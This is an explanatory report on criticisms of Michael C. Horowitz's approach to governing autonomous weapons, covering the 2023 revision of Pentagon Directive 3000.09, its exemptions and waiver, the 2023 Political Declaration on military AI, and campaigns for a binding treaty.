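# Criticisms of Michael C. Horowitz's approach to autonomous weapons governance

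## Horowitz's position and his critics' alternative

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist who led the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, and he has publicly defended that policy since leaving government. Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. Navies have used simple ones for decades, mainly against incoming missiles. Advances in AI have expanded what these weapons might do, and the war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want them, because jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

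Since 2013 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum that works by consensus. Horowitz thinks testing, legal review and clear human responsibility can deal with the dangers. Many states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigners such as Human Rights Watch want a treaty banning some of these weapons.

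### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous. For example, a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself towards that aircraft.

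Horowitz's example of an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an essay for the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, is the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls the gun directly. If more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun picks out and fires at the threats faster than any human could. Crews in the Red Sea have relied on it against Houthi missiles.

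People also describe the human role as "in the loop" or "on the loop." A human in the loop must approve each engagement before the weapon strikes. If the human is on the loop, the weapon can proceed alone, but the human watches and can step in.

Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether the operator or the swarm selected those targets. Classification also depends on how a military uses a weapon. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can fly a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still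 makes the final decision on each target, so a potentially autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one.

Horowitz concludes from such cases that autonomy is a spectrum and depends on both the technology and the choices of the people who use it. He made this argument in October 2026 with Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and frequent co-author, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. This matters for bans, which need a line between prohibited and permitted weapons. Horowitz has pressed the point since at least 2016, when he published an article titled "Ban killer robots? How about defining them first?"

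### His career and his part in the two documents

Horowitz joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2007. In his first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he asks why some armed forces adopt new technology and others fail to, and attributes much of the difference to the money and reorganisation that an innovation requires. He continues to examine what holds militaries back in his later writing on autonomy. In 2014 he was already publishing on "killer robots" with the defence analyst Paul Scharre. His curriculum vitae (Horowitz 2024) lists a fellowship in the Pentagon's policy office in 2013 and several years as a consultant there.

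He joined the Pentagon full time in April 2022 as the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The office's job was to speed up the adoption of technologies such as AI and to promote norms for their use. In July 2023 he announced his promotion to deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, as The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that year in *Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve in new Department of Defense role*. He left in August 2024 and now directs Perry World House, Penn's centre for global policy. He is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, where he runs the programme on defence and national security.

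Horowitz's part in the revised directive is fairly clear. The Pentagon issued it on 25 January 2023, when he was head of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and he has written that his office rewrote it. An earlier role is doubtful. Colin Kahl, the under secretary who hired him, told Alyson Krueger for a profile in Penn's alumni magazine that Horowitz had helped draft one of the first directives on autonomous weapons during his 2013 fellowship. But the original directive dates from November 2012, so Kahl may have been thinking of another document or had the year wrong.

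Sources differ on Horowitz's role in the Political Declaration, a non-binding set of norms for military AI that the United States launched in February 2023. Krueger names him as its author, though she gives him a title he did not receive until five months after the launch. In *Perry World House Q&A* (2024), an interview published by his centre, Horowitz lists the Declaration among the highlights of his time in office, but adds that one accomplishes everything there together with others. He also mentions an article he had co-authored at Penn as one of the Declaration's inspirations. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department presented the Declaration at The Hague. When Horowitz discussed it at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in the event behind *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), his host called it a collaboration between the Defense and State Departments. So he contributed ideas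 and probably text, but the claim that he was its sole author looks like a magazine's simplification.

### Four claims

Horowitz has never set out his approach as a creed, but four claims recur in what he writes and says.

Horowitz holds that no class of autonomous weapon needs a ban. Much of his 2025 essay only reports that the Pentagon's directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, which does not by itself show that all types should be allowed. But he also calls the policy strong, and he urges the Pentagon to explain more clearly that it bans no type of weapon, because officers who wrongly believe otherwise hold back from useful weapons. He concedes that some uses are much harder to justify than others. An algorithm that recognises enemy ships or planes is easier to prove reliable than one that attacks individual people, and he considers a machine that must judge whether a given person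 is a combatant the hardest case. He ties this concession to the present state of the technology.

Horowitz argues that existing law, together with testing and review, is enough to govern autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law already obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. US weapons must pass a legal review, and a weapon would fail if commanders could not use it in line with that law. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from very senior officials. Horowitz adds that the Pentagon has as much reason as anyone to weed out weapons that behave unpredictably, because they are useless to the soldiers who depend on them.

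In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that existing law is not enough because it governs human decisions, and so misses weapons whose software adapts to its surroundings in ways that people cannot readily trace. He begins with a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the drone maker said of the area the swarm attacks. This is weaker evidence of a gap in the law than it sounds, since somebody chose that area and launched the swarm, and the duty to spare civilians already applies to that choice. His point about opaque software is stronger. A legal review depends on predicting what the weapon will do, and it is much less useful if testers cannot do so with confidence. Horowitz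 would presumably answer that such a weapon ought to fail its tests. The remaining disagreement between the two men is factual and concerns how well testing can predict the behaviour of a learning system in a war.

Horowitz argues that a human must be responsible for the use of force but need not supervise each strike. For example, when a ship uses the Phalanx, a defensive gun system, a commander authorises its use to protect the ship, an operator decides to switch it to automatic, and nobody approves the individual shots. In Horowitz's view, those two decisions provide the human judgment that matters, and identifiable people remain accountable for the result.

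Before he joined the government, Horowitz wrote a series of articles, most of them with Kahn or Scharre, on confidence-building measures for military AI. These are steps, short of a treaty, that states take to lower the risk of accidents and misunderstandings. He describes the Declaration as an attempt to build strong voluntary norms as more countries acquire the technology, and he hopes other governments will model their own policies on the directive.

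At a conference in 2022, Horowitz used the phrase "responsible speed" to describe how the United States should adopt the technology, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). Speed is as much a part of his programme as responsibility. He regards autonomous weapons as increasingly necessary for a war in the Indo-Pacific in which American forces may lose their communications.

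### The treaty his critics want

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic set out the main alternative in their 2023 review of the revised directive. The treaty they propose would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of how well humans control them. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, under rules requiring meaningful human control over their use. The two organisations also want US law to impose these limits, including on bodies outside the Pentagon that the directive does not bind, such as the CIA and the police.

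The proposal does not forbid all autonomy in weapons, so it is narrower than the slogan "ban killer robots" suggests. Horowitz's objection that nobody can say where autonomy begins is therefore weaker than it may seem. To apply the ban on targeting people, a lawyer has to ask what the weapon is for, which is often easier to settle than how autonomous it is. A Phalanx used against missiles would most likely be regulated rather than banned. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that lighter rules may be legitimate for systems that defend against attacks by shooting at objects.

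Horowitz and his critics disagree most sharply about autonomous weapons that target people. Horowitz sees their use as a hard technical problem, while his critics think no test result could make it acceptable. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of more than 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, made the moral case at a UN meeting in New York. It argued that a machine senses a person as a collection of data points, and that no computer can recognise a human being as such or grasp what it means to end a life. The campaign called killing on that basis "digital dehumanisation". It also warned that biased data would put already marginalised people at greater risk. Better engineering might address the concern about bias, but the objection to dehumanisation would stand even if the machine never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

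The treaty has wide support but no clear path to adoption. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in favour of new binding rules in early 2023. By November 2026 the number had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That month the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status they left open.

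### Judgment or control

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while most critics ask for "meaningful human control". The wording affects when a human must be involved. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, by learning what it does and deciding that the situation calls for it. Control, as most people use the word, suggests that someone can still influence the weapon after launch.

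Horowitz and the US government reject the critics' phrase "meaningful human control." Horowitz argues that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones such as artillery shells, which nobody can call back once fired. Human Rights Watch replies that "control" is the right word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that prevent harm, whereas "judgment" covers only the first.

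Horowitz's objection works well against anyone who takes control to mean constant supervision, but critics can define it differently. A gunner cannot recall a shell after firing it but has already chosen where it will land, which is arguably a good deal of control. With an autonomous weapon, the machine makes some of that choice later.

Neither side's term has an agreed definition, according to Just Security. It also notes that in 2016 the US mission to the UN defended the vagueness of its own wording as deliberate, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. Horowitz recalls that even a senior US Air Force official spoke of the service's commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government opposes.

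### Whom the critics address

Most of this criticism is aimed at governments. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, writing two years before Horowitz's essay, direct their recommendations to the United States and their objections to the Department of Defense. Stop Killer Robots addressed the assembled states and named neither Horowitz nor his country. Castellanos-Jankiewicz appeals to the leaders about to meet in Geneva. Horowitz does name an opponent, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to which he attributes the phrase "meaningful human control". He also complains that advocacy groups seemed to imagine the Pentagon "stockpiling killer robots in the basement".

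Much of what the critics attack also predates his time in office. The standard of appropriate human judgment dates from 2012. American diplomats in Geneva were objecting to the word "control" by 2020, and in 2021 they proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty, but the code won little support. He also had no official part in the American position at the 2026 conference, two years after he had left office. He is responsible for the revision his office carried out in 2023, his share in the Declaration, and the arguments he has since published under his own name.

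## The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive

The revision lengthened Directive 3000.09 from 15 pages to 24, but Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). He attributed the timing to a Pentagon rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic agreed in a review the following month, and their main complaint was that the policy had not radically changed.

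### How a weapon gets approved

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets general rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment, testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

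An autonomous weapon also needs senior review unless one of four exemptions applies, and so does a weapon that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The service that wants the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, who was Horowitz at the time.

The process has two stages. Before formal development begins, roughly when early design work ends, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look mainly at the design and the plans. They check whether the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, and whether it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check whether the design accounts for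 risks to people and things that are not targets, and they need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official as a reviewer. By this stage, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Fielding covers any operational use, even of prototypes, so a service cannot avoid this stage by calling a deployed weapon an experiment. If the service later changes the software, mission, targets or operating environment so much that the old approval no longer applies, the weapon goes through both stages again.

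The revision also created a working group of officials from across the department. The group advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and helps the reviewers by putting, in Horowitz's words, "the paper package together", but it has no power to approve or reject anything.

### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
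- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by engaging objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

"Operator-supervised" means an operator can step in and end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun fits the exemption for crewed platforms when it protects a crewed ship from missiles. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon meant to attack people. The directive therefore distinguishes between people and objects, as Human Rights Watch wants, but it uses the distinction to decide who must approve a weapon, while Human Rights Watch wants the distinction to determine which weapons are legal.

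The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need." Other officials can only request a waiver, although Human Rights Watch describes this as a power of several high officials. The waiver removes only the special approvals. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and stay in force. But the directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit for a waiver. In a war, when a service most wants a weapon quickly, the deputy secretary could remove the one check that requires senior officials outside that service to agree.

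Congress has since required the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). The requirement also applies to any successor directive. Human Rights Watch had asked for transparent reviews and limited waivers. The law gives Congress some of that transparency but does not limit waivers, and the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

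### The disputed wording

Much of the review by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic compares the 2012 and 2023 texts phrase by phrase. A Pentagon official, whom the review does not name, responded to several of the points at a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023.

The 2012 directive called for procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures. The 2023 version says testing and training "will provide sufficient confidence" that they are. Human Rights Watch considers this weaker and reports no answer from the Pentagon. However, the 2023 section on testing still requires tests "to ensure" that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". "Sufficient confidence" is arguably more accurate, since no set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, leaving the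 research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The revised glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be right for a weapon that targets people or lacks meaningful human control. This disagreement is again one of principle, so better drafting would not settle it.

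The complaint about "unintended engagements", the accidents that the directive exists to prevent, is weaker. The 2012 directive defined them as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 revision replaced that phrase with "against". Human Rights Watch worries that the new definition would miss a weapon that damaged civilian infrastructure and so harmed civilians indirectly. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The full sentence mostly supports the Pentagon, because Human Rights Watch's quotation stops before a clause that includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". However, the definition still excludes damage that the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

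Human Rights Watch also objects that the revision deletes several references to "control", a word that American diplomats had resisted for years. Its example is a 2012 phrase about failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official said that the department had cut the word "for technical accuracy", and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. That answer tends to confirm the suspicion that the wording was deliberate. The practical effect looks small, though, because the old phrase was about somebody hijacking the weapon and had little to do with how closely its operators supervise it. The new text also still requires protection against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

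The complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment" is the strongest. Human Rights Watch notes that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The official merely restated the requirement. In its *Defense Primer* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, quotes a fuller answer from a 2018 US government paper. In that paper, the government called "appropriate" "a flexible term", much as US diplomats had argued in 2016, and said the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon.

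Flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defences and attack drones, but it makes the standard very hard for an outsider to apply. The directive partly specifies who decides whether a weapon allows appropriate judgment, since the senior reviewers must verify that it does. Exempt weapons get no such check, and the reviewers need not publish their reasoning.

Human Rights Watch noticed that the revision had replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less like an obligation. The change turned out to be harmless. The official attributed it to the department's style guide, and a footnote in the review confirms that the guide forbids "shall".

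The two organisations also credited the Pentagon with improvements. Designers must now limit a weapon's attacks to an intended area as well as an intended time. The directive includes the department's ethical principles for AI, including commitments to reduce unintended bias and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The rule on modified weapons could address an old criticism that armed drones had avoided proper review because they first entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

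### The robot dog and the distant missile battery

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, found a more consequential change in the 2023 directive, a new exemption from senior review for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", he said. He asked Breaking Defense to imagine Spot, a four-legged robot, carrying supplies in a war zone. Because the enemy might attack Spot, the army could give it an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior review. If Spot then wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have humans inside.

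The directive's wording supports Kallenborn. The exemption for crewed platforms covers only "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has neither limit, and the directive does not define "defending". An operator must still be able to stop the cannon, so a robot fighting behind enemy lines with its radio jammed would not obviously qualify. The army would also have to test the cannon and review its legality, and commanders would need approval to use it for purposes outside the exemption. Kallenborn has shown that an autonomous cannon could reach the battlefield without senior review, which is a real loosening, but not that the directive would let Spot roam and fight with nobody able to intervene. His point about the tank crew is also a problem for the treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes, because a ban on targeting people would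 need a rule for crewed vehicles too.

Defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out another extension. The 2012 directive already exempted air defences such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which have automatic modes for attacks too fast or too large for a human to handle. The 2023 version also exempts "networked defense where the autonomous weapon system is not co-located with the installation". Breaking Defense took this to mean that the supervisor may be somewhere else, and that the weapon may keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fired in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

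This reading goes further than the text. The clause allows the weapon to be located away from the base it protects, but it does not specify where the supervisor must be. An operator-supervised weapon must also let operators end an engagement after a failure, and the glossary lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. A battery that nobody could stop after it lost its communications link would therefore seem to fall outside the exemption. But the directive does not specify what the battery must do when the link is lost.

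The 2012 directive explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to choose new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 revision drops that sentence. A safeguard remains, since a drone built to pick its own targets when jammed would now count as having an autonomous mode and would need senior review. Still, it is strange to leave the rule ambiguous here, because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

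### Whether a clearer procedure speeds development

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to curb proliferation. Human Rights Watch also suggests that the greater detail may accelerate development, but it cites an email from Klare for this, so it does not independently support his view.

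Scharre described much the same effect without criticizing it. He is not a neutral judge, since he has written with Horowitz and, as his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) notes, led the group that drafted the original directive. He said that the old version required officials to get a review without explaining how to start one, and that the new version supplied "the mechanics".

The critics and the original drafter agree that the procedure became easier to use. That doesn't show that the change produced more autonomous weapons, and none of them names a weapon that the revision sped up. A usable procedure might equally catch weapons that would otherwise have escaped review because nobody understood the process.

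The record of reviews would help to settle this, but very little of it is public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no programme had met the conditions, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. The first explanation is plausible, because the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental even in 2023. At the January 2023 briefing the official would not repeat the 2019 statement and declined to discuss individual weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Some members of Congress may know more, because a separate law requires annual reports to the defence committees,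 until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

Horowitz's replies address only part of this criticism. He called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", which fairly describes most of the new wording. He also told reporters that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". This is true in the sense he seems to have meant, because senior officials still make the decision, but the new exemptions changed which weapons they review. He is correct that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, which is what Human Rights Watch objects to.

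Horowitz also stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Strictly, its general rules apply to design and testing, but it does not require senior review until formal development. Researchers can therefore experiment without permission from three of the Pentagon's top officials, but a military service may have invested years in a weapon before any of those officials has to consider whether it should exist.

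The 2023 review criticizes the Department of Defense's written policy and does not allege a secret stockpile, so Horowitz's complaint that advocacy groups imagine killer robots in the Pentagon's basement does not apply to it. The review asked whether any weapon had ever gone through the process. The Pentagon could have answered with a number, without naming any weapon.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

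On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The department must also review the directive every year, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. One stated aim of the memorandum is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

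A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) treats the 2023 directive as a safeguard worth protecting and warns that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warns that an adversary might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would expel US forces from its bases. He asked Hegseth to answer his questions by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had studied this danger.

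Horowitz, by contrast, told NOTUS for its news report on the order, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not very concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he also said Congress could make a difference with "legislation that enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. This brings him somewhat closer to Human Rights Watch, which has wanted a national law all along, though one that includes prohibitions.

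In the same report, a Pentagon official misdescribed the department's own policy, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz rejects the idea that it should.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile written rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. NOTUS objects that the draft still does not spell out what human judgment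 would look like. It is right on this point, because the draft lists features of the machine but does not say how much thinking the person must do.

Read strictly, the requirements for supervision and intervention would go beyond the directive, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons that no operator can override. But the draft lacks the ban the campaigners want, on autonomous weapons that target people, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and, as NOTUS reports, to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

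The 90 days ran out in early September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new directive by early December 2026, although it may have finished one without releasing it. As far as the public record goes, the 2023 text still applies, including its undefined standard of judgment, its exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and its waiver. Meanwhile, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and its planners want it in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers, and any that choose their own targets will have to pass the review, fit an exemption or get a waiver.

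## The non-binding Political Declaration on military AI

On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon issued its revised directive, the State Department published the Political Declaration at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI (known as REAIM). The declaration offered other countries a set of principles based on the same ideas as the directive. No other country publicly endorsed it for the next eight months. American diplomats then agreed a new text with other governments, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that about thirty states had joined.

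### What the endorsing states promise

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the November text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration. Under its ten measures, states should review the legality of their military AI, give it well-defined uses and test it throughout its life. Senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Users should have enough training to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. The measures also cover unintended bias, auditing and safeguards against failure.

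Without taking on new legal obligations, endorsing states also promise to carry out the measures, declare their support publicly, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and keep talking to one another.

The measures cover much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks include payroll software, tools that help decide promotions, and intelligence analysis. But the measures do not require endorsers to give up any weapon, keep a human in the loop, limit where or for how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, or admit inspectors. The Pentagon's own directive is stricter in places, notably in its limits on time and area and its senior review. The United States therefore asked less of other countries than it already required of itself, which made the Declaration easier to endorse and less likely to change what anyone did.

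Endorsements grew quickly at first. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* gives a count of 47 states in November 2023, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* gives 58 a year later. The endorsers included Britain, Germany, Ukraine and Israel, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. More than half of the early endorsers were European, although Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic also joined.

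### What changed between February and November 2023

The first version had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. These are the main differences:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans should keep control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
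| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Switching systems off | Designers should build in the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system | Deactivation is one example of a suitable safeguard |
| Exports | States should discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |
| Auditing | Methods and data should be auditable | They should also be transparent, but only to defence personnel |
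| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers most of the changes either improvements or trivial. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), he also wrongly reports that the states dropped their commitment to further discussions, which now appears among the promises that follow the ten measures. He does not discuss the weaker wording on deactivation or the loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard that American diplomats had defended in Geneva for years. Perhaps governments that prefer the word "control" would not accept that standard.

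Depp does regret the loss of the nuclear commitment. He attributes the loss to endorsers who felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. But in 2024 about sixty countries endorsed the outcome document of the next REAIM summit, in Seoul, which contained almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons.

The deletion did not change American policy. When CSIS asked Horowitz about AI and nuclear command in January 2024, he pointed to the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which requires human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have now accepted some version of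 the principle, but they have not agreed what it means in practice. Most of the Declaration's endorsers have no nuclear weapons, so the deleted sentence would have applied to few of them.

### Enforcement and prohibitions

Arms-control and human rights groups criticised the Declaration from the day it appeared. They addressed the US government and did not name Horowitz.

In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (Arms Control Association, 2023), Michael Klare called the declaration's principles commendable but objected that they are not enforceable rules. He wrote that any state, including the United States, could endorse the declaration and profess to follow it while breaking its promises "with impunity".

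Klare is right about the Declaration's legal force, but his point can only apply to the measures it adds, such as testing, training and oversight, because international humanitarian law binds every state whether or not it endorses the Declaration. An outsider would struggle to show that a state had violated those added measures, since much of the text depends on the word "appropriate", and each state decides what is appropriate and how much to publish about it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would give other governments a definite rule to cite, although major powers sometimes break treaties too.

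The campaign Stop Killer Robots objected in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that the text prohibited nothing, not even systems that people cannot meaningfully control, and set no limits on the duration, area or scale of an attack. It also called the Declaration a step backwards from a proposal at the UN in which the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea had recognised that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. Ousman Noor, who handled the campaign's relations with governments, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", Gizmodo reported.

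Noor's comparison of the two texts is accurate, but the United States had not abandoned the earlier proposal. The State Department told Breaking Defense in March 2023 that it would keep promoting the joint proposal in Geneva, and that the Declaration was separate and complementary. In May, the United States and six other countries submitted draft articles there that included a section on prohibited weapons. But *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, describes the draft as meant to clarify what existing law already required. It would not have created the new ban on targeting people that the campaign wants. Noor's comparison therefore exaggerates how much the United States had retreated, because its better offer also largely restated current law.

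### Whether the Declaration draws effort away from a treaty

Human Rights Watch was more worried that the Declaration might displace new law. Mary Wareham told the Geneva meeting, in the group's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, that voluntary measures may appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". She feared that the American and Dutch initiatives from The Hague could encourage more investment in autonomous weapons, because both accept such weapons if they comply with existing law and principles.

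There is little sign that the Declaration drew supporters away from the treaty. Austria, one of the treaty's leading advocates, endorsed the Declaration and helped run its working groups. The number of countries in favour of binding rules also grew while the Declaration was gathering endorsements. Wareham's suspicion fits American conduct in Geneva better, since the United States has repeatedly offered non-binding texts there instead of a treaty.

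One of the State Department's two main answers in its reply to Breaking Defense was that the Geneva talks cover only weapons, while armed forces use AI for many other purposes. This is a good reason to have something besides a weapons treaty. For example, software that recommends targets to a human officer is not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could miss it. But this wider use of AI is not a reason to make the rules voluntary. Stop Killer Robots (2026) now wants legal rules to cover the wider range of military AI too.

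The department also replied that treaty negotiations would be premature and would probably fail, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It suggested that treaty supporters accept the joint proposal as an intermediate step.

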